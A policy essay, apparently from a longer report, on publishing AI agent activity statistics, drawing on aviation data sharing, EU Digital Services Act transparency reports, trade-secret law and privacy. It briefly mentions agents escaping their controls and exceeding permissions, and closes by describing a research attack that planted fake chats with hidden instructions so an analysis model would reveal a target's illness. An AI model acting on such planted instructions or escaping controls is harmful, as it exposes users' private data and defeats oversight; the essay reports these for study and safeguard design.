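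Immunity is valuable to a pilot or an airline because the FAA can penalise them. AI companies face few specific penalties for what their agents do, so a government has less to offer in return for their data. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would want to grant immunity after the recent run of agents escaping their controls. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the proposed exchange offers no formal legal protection and instead relies on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats.

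Airlines and AI companies also have different commercial interests in sharing data. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and competitors learn little from how often an airline's pilots descend too fast. An AI company's figures on run length or automated research could show rivals how advanced its agents are. Flagged events, such as attempts to exceed permissions, are less revealing, so they suit the aviation model better than most autonomy statistics.

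### How to test whether confidentiality helps

The airline data doesn't isolate the effect of confidentiality protection, because protection arrived alongside FAA pressure and better technology. It would help to compare the share of flights that airlines capture on the same type of aircraft in Europe, where monitoring is a legal duty, and in the United States, where it is voluntary. Both systems protect the data, so if European airlines captured a much larger share, the legal duty would look more important than the choice to take part.

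A trial could test whether AI companies report more events when their figures stay confidential. Suppose five companies agree to report ten kinds of flagged event. A regulator randomly selects five kinds for publication under each company's name and keeps the rest confidential, then swaps the two groups after six months. Auditors draw 500 flagged events of each kind from every company's logs and check how many appear in its reports. If companies reported 95% of events when the figures were confidential and 70% when they were public, confidentiality would have improved reporting. If the shares were about equal, confidentiality would have to be justified by trade secrets or security.

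The auditors would need access to the original logs, since a company could also make its figures look better by recording less. They should measure how long each hazard appeared in the data before someone fixed it. If companies reported more events confidentially but took longer to fix the causes, the fuller data might not make anyone safer.

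## What the EU Digital Services Act shows about mandatory public reports

Advocates of mandatory reporting want AI companies to publish regular statistics, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires of online platforms. Platforms must report on their content moderation, which includes removing posts and suspending accounts. They have filed billions of records, but the same platform has often reported very different figures for the same activity in two places.

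### What platforms must disclose

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

| Duty | What the company discloses | Who sees it | When |
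|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports (Articles 15, 24 and 42) | Total moderation decisions, complaints, use of automation | The public | Yearly, or twice a year for the largest services |
| User numbers (Article 24) | Average monthly users in the EU | The public | Every six months |
| Transparency Database (Articles 17 and 24) | A record of each moderation decision and the reason for it | The public | "Without undue delay" |
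| Risk assessments and independent audits (Articles 34 and 37; largest services only) | How the company assesses and reduces risks, and whether an auditor thinks it complies | The public | Yearly |
| Researcher access (Article 40; largest services only) | Public data, and some non-public data for vetted researchers | Researchers | On request |

The reports and the database should describe the same events. If a platform makes a million moderation decisions between July and December, it should submit a million records to the database and give the same total in its report, so outsiders can check one against the other without seeing the platform's internal systems.

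### Early problems with the database

The database opened in September 2023, and 16 of the first 17 platforms that the Commission designated as very large submitted records within 100 days. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in that period and compared them with the platforms' own reports.

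The periods overlapped only partly, so small differences mean little, but some differences were large. TikTok reported removing 45% of non-advertising content automatically, but the share in its database records was 95%. X reported 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days but submitted only 466,000 records in the 100-day period. It marked none of those records as automated, although in its report it attributed 74% of its actions on accounts to automated tools.

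The database's design caused some of the trouble. It had no category for decisions about a whole account, so platforms filed many of them under "other". None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the content. Snapchat credited hundreds of decisions to "trusted flaggers" before any organisation held that official status, probably because Snapchat ran its own programme with the same name. AI companies could easily make a similar mistake with words such as "session" and "approval", which they already define in their own ways.

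More records didn't necessarily help. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used 1.58 billion records to study whether the same eight platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They looked for abrupt changes in the number of decisions and the delay before each one from March to October, and examined the largest spikes. They found no meaningful change, but they couldn't tell whether the platforms had done nothing new or had made changes that weren't visible in the database. For example, the largest TikTok spike they examined came from mass account suspensions, and TikTok's stated reasons were too general to show any connection with the elections.

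The database also doesn't show how much content users posted, so the 2023 audit had to divide the number of decisions by the number of users instead.

### The move to common templates

Until July 2025, platforms chose their own file formats, labels and categories for transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a machine-readable template. Platforms began collecting data for it on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due at the end of February 2026. The template breaks the data down by content category, EU country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

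The rules also require companies that correct a report to keep the old version. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's first report after about a month, and the original remains available. AI companies that publish figures voluntarily have no such duty.

Readers can now easily compare how many decisions different platforms made about scams or the protection of minors, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The reporting template uses the same categories as the DSA Transparency Database, so software can look for mismatches between the two.

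Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) ran that check in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using the first new reports from the eight platforms and 630 million database records from the same six months. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative because content broke their rules.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the report | Report total divided by database total |
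|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 |
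| X | None | 20.87 million | Not applicable |

Different labels could explain some of the gaps, but not the largest ones. Snapchat's database records attribute 1.76 million decisions to notices from outsiders, while its report attributes fewer than 3,000, so Snapchat may have labelled the source differently in each. But its database records total only 2.45 million, about an eighth of the number of own-initiative decisions in its report.

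Trujillo and colleagues couldn't establish why the figures differed or which were right, and they couldn't find decisions that a platform had left out of both places. Records also often reached the database late. X's median delay in submitting a record was 31 days, while LinkedIn's was close to zero.

The template also calls for accuracy figures for each platform's automated moderation in all 24 official EU languages. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for every language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave only overall figures.

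Even the completed fields need careful reading. Facebook reported that its software had 100% accuracy but only 52% recall, meaning it caught 52% of rule-breaking content. Both figures can be true if rule-breaking is rare. Suppose 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the software catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two others. It makes 50 mistakes in a million, so its accuracy is 99.995%, which rounds to 100%, even though it misses almost half of the rule-breaking posts. An AI company could likewise report that its monitoring judged 99.99% of agent actions correctly, even if it missed half of the harmful ones.

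### The Commission's response

The Commission has mostly treated the mismatches as a technical problem. On 2 December 2026, more than three years after the database opened, it discussed them with the largest platforms and national regulators, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission told participants that the data must be "complete, accurate and comparable", and they agreed to cooperate.

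The Commission's first fine under the Act concerned other transparency duties. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 after finding that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Six weeks earlier, the Commission had announced similar preliminary findings on researcher access against TikTok and Meta (European Commission, 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). A missing archive or a blocked researcher is probably easier to prove than a wrong total, which a regulator can show only with a reliable count of its own.

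Compulsory risk assessments have proved useful in enforcement. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission alleges that Meta failed to protect users from scam advertisements. It points out that Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly assessments for Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the findings, but a series of dated reports makes it harder for a company to argue that a problem is new.

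*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic and lengthy, and Tech Policy Press built an AI search tool to help people get through them. Some numbers also lack context. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that covered all AI-generated videos on the platform.

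### ChatGPT's user numbers

The DSA already makes some AI services publish one usage figure, their average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search features averaged 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, according to figures quoted by Travel Tomorrow. The average reached 159 million by March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and 185.6 million by September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

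This simple figure led to heavier legal duties for OpenAI. It passed the 45 million threshold in the report for September 2025, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI must meet the heavier duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. These include assessing ChatGPT's risks, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers access to data. The Commission still took about ten months to designate ChatGPT after the first qualifying figure was published.

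User numbers can also be inaccurate. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues found that this figure was 65% higher than the number of possible users, even counting every business and a typical month's foreign tourists. Google attributes some overcounting to privacy limits on tracking people across devices. An error of that size wouldn't change whether a service with 185 million users faces the heavier rules, but it could for a service with close to 45 million.

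Readers can also learn almost nothing about agents from the ChatGPT figure. Someone who searches for one recipe in a month counts the same as someone who has an agent search the web all day. The DSA's guidance on user numbers excludes bots, so when an agent visits another company's platform, that platform shouldn't count it as a user.

OpenAI and Anthropic also file moderation reports on the new template, but these cover enforcement of the law and the companies' own rules, not how independently agents work. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that a common template can be an awkward fit for a new kind of service. OpenAI counts some warnings to users as suspensions of service, and it reports the response time for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If one subcategory had 10,000 notices with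 a median response time of one hour, and two others had ten notices each with medians of 30 and 50 hours, this method would give 30 hours for the whole category, even though about half of all the notices took an hour or less.

After January, researchers might try to use the DSA to study ChatGPT's agents. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission to answer many questions about the designation only as it begins to supervise the service.

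### Counting events and grading autonomy

An agent's autonomy is a matter of degree, unlike a platform's choice to remove a post or leave it up. The DSA has already tested whether companies can report matters of degree consistently, because it requires platforms to state, for each decision in the database, whether software made it fully, partially or not at all. This requirement is the DSA's closest equivalent to an autonomy statistic, and it has worked badly.

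Most of the inconsistencies in Trujillo and colleagues' 2023 audit concerned automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic removal in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, and they did the same in the second half of 2025. Meta may regard the process as only partly automated because its staff check the software's accuracy. The clearest example of inconsistency is YouTube's advertising decisions. The totals in the database and the report were within 2% of each other, but the difference between the shares involving automation was statistically as large as the difference between 16% and 84%.

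The lesson for reporting on agents is to ask companies for facts instead of autonomy ratings. Two companies might disagree about whether an agent was "fully autonomous", but they could more easily agree on whether a person approved a particular tool call before it ran.

The Act's public database of individual decisions would be much harder to copy for AI agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion internal agent decisions from August 2026 alone, well above the 630 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in six months. Without such a database, regulators would need another record to compare with a company's totals, such as the logs that some customers keep. Platforms also have to tell users why they removed a post, so users can notice a decision missing from the database, whereas an agent may delete a file without anyone outside the company knowing.

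### A draft template for agent activity

A template in the DSA's style could begin with the company and its role (developer, product maker or deployer), the product, the reporting period, a version number and any changes in method. Companies would file monthly figures every quarter and publish them within two months, the same delay the DSA allows its largest services. All fields would show internal and customer use separately.

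| Field | Unit | Further breakdown | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Number | Product | A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or someone stops it |
| Working time | Agent-hours | Product | Count every subagent; exclude time spent waiting for people |
| Run length | Minutes (median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles) | Product | Use elapsed time for each turn, excluding waits; calculate from individual turns |
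| Tool calls requested | Number | Reading, reversible change, irreversible change, payment | Only the company that runs the scaffold counts the call |
| Outcome of each request | Number | Person approved, standing setting allowed, person refused, software blocked | Count the final decision once; the four outcomes must add up to all requests |
| Interrupted turns | Number | Product | Exclude approvals and answers to the agent's questions |
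| Monitored tool calls | Percentage | Type of action, as above | Count calls that monitoring software actually checked |

Suppose a coding agent requests 1,000 tool calls. A person approves 40 and refuses 10, a standing setting allows 945, and software blocks five. The company would report all four numbers. Readers could then see that a person individually approved 4% of the requests, and they wouldn't have to rely on the company's opinion of how autonomous the agent was.

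*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's DSA data, proposes three kinds of checks that a regulator could apply to these files. An internal check would reject a file if the four outcomes didn't add up to the total. Simple checks like this can catch mistakes. For example, X's first report on the new template listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. An external check would compare the company's figures with another record, such as customers' logs. A historical check would flag a sudden change, such as working time tripling while the number of turns stayed the same.

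Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks before publication and clearer definitions. They would also let companies add data that don't fit the template, under set conditions. Under a similar rule, an AI company could report a new kind of agent separately instead of forcing it into the wrong field, as platforms did when they filed account suspensions under "other".

### Testing whether the reports are worth their cost

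The value of these reports depends on how much work they take and what people do with them. A regulator could try out the agent template for two years and have each company record the staff time spent on each field. Before the first filing, officials would write down how they might respond to each figure, such as by inspecting a company whose individual approvals fell sharply while irreversible actions rose. At the end, they would publish a list of the decisions and outside research that had used each field, and drop the fields that took a lot of staff time and changed nothing. ChatGPT's user number would probably pass this test, since that one figure brought the service under much stricter supervision.

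The trial should also test whether companies' figures are reproducible. Two teams at each company could separately calculate a quarter's figures from the same logs. If their counts of individual approvals differed by 20%, the definition wouldn't yet be reliable enough for comparing companies.

Platforms' DSA reports on the first half of 2027, due by the end of August, will be another test of mandatory reporting because they will be the first to cover a period entirely after the Commission's workshop. If YouTube's report total falls from about 180 times its database total to nearly the same number, guidance may be enough to make compulsory figures reliable. If the gap barely changes, the Commission will need to investigate the underlying records and penalise inaccurate reporting before anyone can fairly judge the reports' value.

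## Whether publication would reveal trade secrets

Agent statistics could help a rival estimate how much business an agent brings in, how well it works and who uses it. AI companies therefore have more reason to worry about disclosure than platforms, which lose little when competitors learn how many posts they removed. But most of the figures in the draft template would support only rough guesses, and American courts have recently tolerated laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their own activity.

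### What a competitor could infer

A rival could use a company's action volume to estimate its revenue, but only roughly. Suppose a company reports that its customers' agents made 2 billion tool calls in a quarter. A rival might guess that each call uses about 5,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that customers pay about $3 per million tokens. That would imply 10 trillion tokens and $30 million in sales. But if the true average could be anywhere from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per call, sales could range from $12 million to $120 million, even before accounting for discounts. The rival's estimate of the computing power needed to serve those customers would be just as rough.

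Call volume is more revealing when every company has to report it. If the industry total is 5 billion calls, this company has 40% of them, and rivals can track that share each quarter. They would still have to allow for coding agents making far more calls per job than booking agents.

Run length and intervention rates reveal more about a product's quality. A rival can already learn a good deal by buying the product and giving it the same jobs, but it can't see how well the product works for thousands of other customers. Frequently published figures could also reveal the results of experiments. If a company redesigned its approval screen in March and interruptions halved in April, competitors could copy the design without testing it. Quarterly averages would obscure most such effects.

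Breakdowns by sector can reveal a company's customers and plans. If its payment calls in insurance rose from 1 million to 60 million in a quarter, a rival would probably conclude that the company had signed a large insurer, and might send sales staff to other insurers.

Competitors could not learn how to build an agent from any of these figures. The most revealing ones concern internal research, such as how a company divides its computing power, which Chan and colleagues rated as highly sensitive. If a company reported moving a fifth of its research computing into one line of work, competitors would know where it expected progress, but they would still have to find the method themselves.

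Publishing other figures would mainly embarrass the company. A high rate of blocked actions might reduce its sales, but wouldn't help rivals build a better agent. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that California law treats information as a trade secret when it is valuable because others don't know it. Rivals' sales staff would find a bad number very valuable, and a company could argue that this makes it a trade secret. But the harm would come from customers learning something relevant to their choice, which is one of the purposes of disclosure.

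### Figures that companies have given to the government

A number can be legally protected even if it doesn't reveal a method. In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the U.S. Department of Agriculture for each participating store's annual food stamp sales. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that the department could refuse. Freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information, and the Court held that the exemption covers at least information that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Lower courts had required proof of substantial competitive harm.

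Under this rule, an agency could usually withhold a bare count of tool calls if the company kept the count private and filed it under a promise of confidentiality. For newer requests, the agency must also reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and courts have differed on how much this requirement adds. The exemption wouldn't cover a number the company had already published, such as OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays. It also wouldn't stop Congress from ordering publication.

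### When disclosure takes property

If Congress ordered publication, companies could argue that the government was taking their property and had to pay for it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of its research data. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that the outcome depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. The law did so between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its products.

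A new law on agent statistics could avoid much of this problem by giving companies notice. If Congress announced in 2027 that a regulator would publish figures for 2028, companies would have no promise of secrecy to rely on. Publishing figures that companies had already filed under a confidential scheme such as ARI's would be riskier. AI companies could also point out that Monsanto received a licence in exchange for its data, whereas they would have to report just to keep selling their existing products.

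A recent case about drug prices tested both this argument and the one about compelled speech. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report costs, revenue, profits and the reasons for large price rises. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon, rejected the industry's claim that every such disclosure would be a taking. Drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon law had allowed public-interest disclosures for decades, so they couldn't reasonably expect absolute secrecy. The economic damage would also vary between disclosures.

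A court might decide differently for AI companies, whose industry has a much shorter history of regulation. A bare count could qualify as property, since the definition Oregon uses includes "production data" and compilations of information. But a company would have to show that publishing that count damaged it, which would probably be hard because turning 2 billion tool calls into a revenue figure takes guesswork.

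Oregon's experience also shows that companies claim secrecy freely when a claim has no consequences for them. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The total had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to the state agency's annual report, which the drug makers' trade association cited in court. As of the 2025 ruling, the state had never published anything a manufacturer claimed as a secret.

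### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. Courts are most suspicious of laws that compel opinions. They apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, unless the speech is commercial. For commercial speech, the government usually has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

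In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The law also required companies to report numbers, including how many posts they had flagged in each category. The requirements to report numbers probably failed too, because a company couldn't produce them without taking a position on what counts as hate speech.

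A count of tool calls involves no such position, so the ruling probably wouldn't protect it. A count of "deceptive" or "misaligned" actions is easier to challenge. This gives legislators another reason to ask whether a person approved a call rather than how autonomous the agent was.

In the Oregon case, Koh similarly contrasted the "politically fraught" categories in *X Corp.* with economic facts about products on the market, and held that Oregon's reports were commercial speech. The dissenting judge, Carlos Bea, thought Oregon couldn't make manufacturers explain their pricing strategy, but even he accepted that it could require them to report total sales revenue.

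The closest ruling on bare figures came on 9 November 2026, in a challenge by business groups to California's climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court distinguished between emissions by who produces them:

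| Required disclosure | The court's preliminary view | Nearest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | Probably lawful | Tool calls and working time that a company counts on its own systems |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control (Scope 3) | Probably unlawful | Estimates of what agents do in other companies' software |
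| A report on the company's climate-related financial risks (a separate law, SB 261) | Probably unlawful | A narrative about the dangers of handing research to agents |

By this reasoning, a count from a company's own logs would have little trade secret protection. The status of intervention rates is less clear, because they describe what customers do, although customers do it while using the company's own product. A developer could object to being required to estimate how customers supervise agents that run in software the developer doesn't control.

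The court was much more troubled by the narrative report than by the emissions figures, which it connected to investors' decisions. Koh likewise notes that consumer curiosity alone generally isn't a substantial government interest. A law on agent statistics would therefore need a stated use for each figure, and no regulator has yet supplied one.

### xAI's challenge in California

The closest AI case concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a 12-topic summary of their datasets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that disclosure would show competitors how to reverse-engineer its models, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court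 Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block California's AI model training disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found xAI's account too general, which was the main reason xAI lost on trade secrets. On speech, extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial information that helps people choose between models. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced more evidence.

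One of the 12 topics is the number of data points in the datasets, which developers may give "in general ranges". If xAI can't explain how even a list of its data sources would help a rival, another company would struggle to explain how publishing a range for its number of tool calls would cause harm.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November, and the court hadn't ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Supreme Court could also change the law for every state. In June it asked for the federal government's views on the drug makers' appeal, which Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, reads as a sign that it is considering taking the case. The appeal asks how strictly courts should examine reporting duties and whether companies in highly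 regulated industries can expect their trade secrets to stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*. A win for the drug makers on the first question could endanger many reporting laws, including one on agents.

### Confidential information in EU filings

EU law distinguishes more explicitly between counts and explanations. The Digital Services Act lets the largest services remove confidential information from the public versions of their risk assessments and audit reports, provided they send regulators the full versions and explain what they removed. This exception doesn't cover moderation totals or user numbers, so OpenAI can't withhold ChatGPT's EU user count as confidential. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain under it, which would cover figures reported to the AI Office.

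People can still ask EU institutions for documents, and companies that object generally have to give specific reasons. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that a drug company's clinical study report was confidential. The company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. An aggregate count would probably get less automatic protection under that approach than under *Argus Leader*.

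### Redacted crash reports

Since 2021 the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Companies can choose to claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

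Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for all three fields. Outsiders could count its reported crashes and see where they happened, but they couldn't see which software version was involved or what the car did. Waymo let NHTSA publish its written accounts. When *The Washington Post* sued for the withheld fields, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version performed. That is a real competitive interest, but safety researchers also wanted the software version so they could judge each version's performance.

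For agents, a regulator could let companies redact descriptions but not counts, and require a reason for each redaction. It could also make trade secret claims expire, perhaps after a year, since a two-year-old version of an agent is unlikely to interest a rival much.

### Figures that companies publish anyway

Companies' own disclosures weaken the broadest trade-secret claims. In a commentary on the xAI case, Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published the kind of training-data summaries that xAI calls trade secrets. OpenAI has also disclosed its researchers' use of agents, and Anthropic has disclosed how many agents are at work inside the company. If such figures gave competitors a large advantage, the companies would probably have kept them private.

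This evidence is limited because the companies chose which figures to publish and when. A company may be happy to announce that agent use has quintupled but would be harmed by having to report a fall. Anthropic, which has published more than most of its rivals, still redacted much of what it showed METR. Voluntary disclosure therefore shows that a type of figure can be safe to publish, but later values of the same figure might not be.

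The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues more broadly that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about how their systems are built and how they operate. If companies alone decide what counts as sensitive, outsiders cannot tell whether they are withholding a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

### Too much information for competitors

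Published figures could also help a few large companies avoid competing. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Each supplier could now see whether its rivals were offering discounts, so secret price cuts no longer won much business.

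If three developers could see one another's volumes every month, each would quickly know when a rival's cheaper product was winning customers and could match its price before the rival gained much. Developers would then have less reason to cut prices. Agent statistics would contain no prices, which makes this danger smaller.

American competition agencies once offered a rule of thumb for sharing price and cost data in health care. A third party had to manage the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five providers had to contribute, and none could account for more than 25% of any statistic. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, but it illustrates how hard it would be to anonymize data from frontier developers. If five companies had 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% of all tool calls, the industry total would fail the test because two companies would exceed the 25% limit.

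Companies could also use the figures to coordinate for good reasons. If they agreed to slow down automated research, each would need to know how much computing power the others were giving to agents. The government would need to be involved, since a private agreement among competitors to limit output could break antitrust law.

### What each remedy would cost

Suppose a company's agents make 600 million tool calls in the first quarter, 900 million in the second and 1.4 billion in the third. The table shows what the public would know in December under different rules.

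| Rule | What the public would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures after two months | 600 million, 900 million, 1.4 billion | Nothing |
| Exact figures after a year | Figures up to the third quarter of the previous year | The whole of this year's rise |
| Ranges (500 million to 1 billion; 1 to 2 billion) | The lower range twice, then the higher one | The 50% rise in the second quarter |
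| An index, with the first quarter set at 100 | 100, 150, 233 | The company's size, and so its rate of incidents |
| Industry total | The combined growth of all companies | Which company grew |
| Confidential filing | Nothing | Everything, unless officials act on it |

Delaying publication protects trade secrets because older figures are less valuable to competitors, but they are also less useful to regulators and the public. Even the Workforce Transparency Act's 91-day wait would have hidden most of the recent jump in OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays while it was happening. A year's delay would suit economists studying long-term trends much better than officials looking for early warnings.

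Ranges conceal exact figures, but they can also make small changes look large. If one range ended at 1 billion calls, a company that grew by only 2%, from 990 million to 1.01 billion, would move up to the next range. Narrower ranges would reduce this distortion but give trade secrets less protection.

A company that publishes its exact incident rate can reveal its volume of agent-hours if its incident count is also known. In the earlier comparison, Company A had 19 incidents, or 0.38 per million agent-hours. Anyone who knew both numbers could divide the count by the rate and find that its agents had worked for 50 million hours. If the company gave its rate only as "between 0.3 and 0.5", rivals who knew the count could narrow its agent-hours only to between 38 million and 63 million. Readers could still see that its rate was much lower than Company B's rate of 2.5.

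Industry totals are a worse tradeoff. There are so few leading developers that totals would do little to protect each company's trade secrets, yet they would still hide which company is behind a worrying trend.

Confidential filing protects companies best, but it doesn't remove the legal risk. Koh's opinion cites an earlier Ninth Circuit case that applied strict scrutiny to a law even though the reports it required were confidential. Publication by a regulator might be legally safer than making companies post figures themselves, because the Supreme Court has suggested that a state may publish financial forms it requires fundraisers to file.

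The best rule depends on the figure. Companies could publish exact proportions, such as the share of tool calls that a person approved, without revealing how many calls there were. They could give volumes in ranges and file the breakdown of research computing confidentially. A sector breakdown would need a minimum number of customers in each category, because otherwise the totals might reveal a single new contract.

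### How to settle the dispute

Pending cases will decide what governments may require, but not how much publication would harm companies. A regulator could measure that harm directly by asking a panel of industry analysts to estimate several companies' revenue, computing capacity and largest markets from public information, then giving them a year of agent statistics and asking again. The companies would give the regulator the true answers confidentially. If the statistics cut the typical error in the revenue estimates from 40% to 35%, the claim of competitive harm would look weak. A cut from 40% to 10% would justify publishing ranges or delaying publication.

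The same panel could compare exact figures with ranges, quarterly figures with yearly ones, and volumes with approval rates. A second panel, made up of safety researchers, could use each version to identify companies whose agents had become riskier, and their answers could be checked against confidential incident records. A regulator could then choose the version that helped the researchers most while helping competitors least.

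## Whether statistics can be published without exposing users

A figure that is useless to a company's rivals can still expose one of its customers. Suppose a developer publishes the number of payments that agents made for vets in Wales, and only one Welsh practice uses agents. Anyone who knows this can tell from the figure how many payments agents made for that practice.

Calculating the statistics can create privacy risks beyond those of publishing them. Companies may collect and keep detailed logs that they would otherwise delete, and a government entitled to check the figures might use those logs to see what particular people were doing. Rounding the published totals does not reduce either risk.

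### When one customer dominates a figure

Agent activity is harder to anonymise than a count of people because one customer can contribute almost all of it. In the earlier example, a developer's payment calls in insurance reached 60 million after it signed a large insurer. If 40 customers contributed to that total but the insurer made 58 million of the calls, the published figure is within about 3% of the insurer's own volume.

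Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that its analysis covers broad patterns and never a specific customer's behaviour. Publishing the insurance total would come close to breaking such a promise, even though it is an aggregate figure.

Extreme percentiles have the same weakness. The 1,000 longest turns in a million probably come from many customers. But if law firms account for 20,000 of those turns, only 20 exceed the 99.9th percentile for law firms, and one firm that runs document reviews overnight could produce all of them.

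### Minimum group sizes

The usual protection is to publish a figure only if enough customers contribute to it. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, does this by sorting similar conversations into groups and discarding any group with too few accounts or conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model then writes a description of each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. The definition of private information is broad enough to cover details that could identify a 15-person business. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information.

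An attacker can defeat a minimum group size by supplying the rest of the group's chats. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real conversations. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted fake chats resembling that person's, one fewer than the minimum. The group could then reach the minimum only if another chat, ideally the target's, joined it. The fake chats also contained hidden instructions for the model to reveal the target's illness. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no false answers.

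Anthropic told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later had outside testers audit the tool, and they couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover someone who knows how a study will work and plants conversations in advance.

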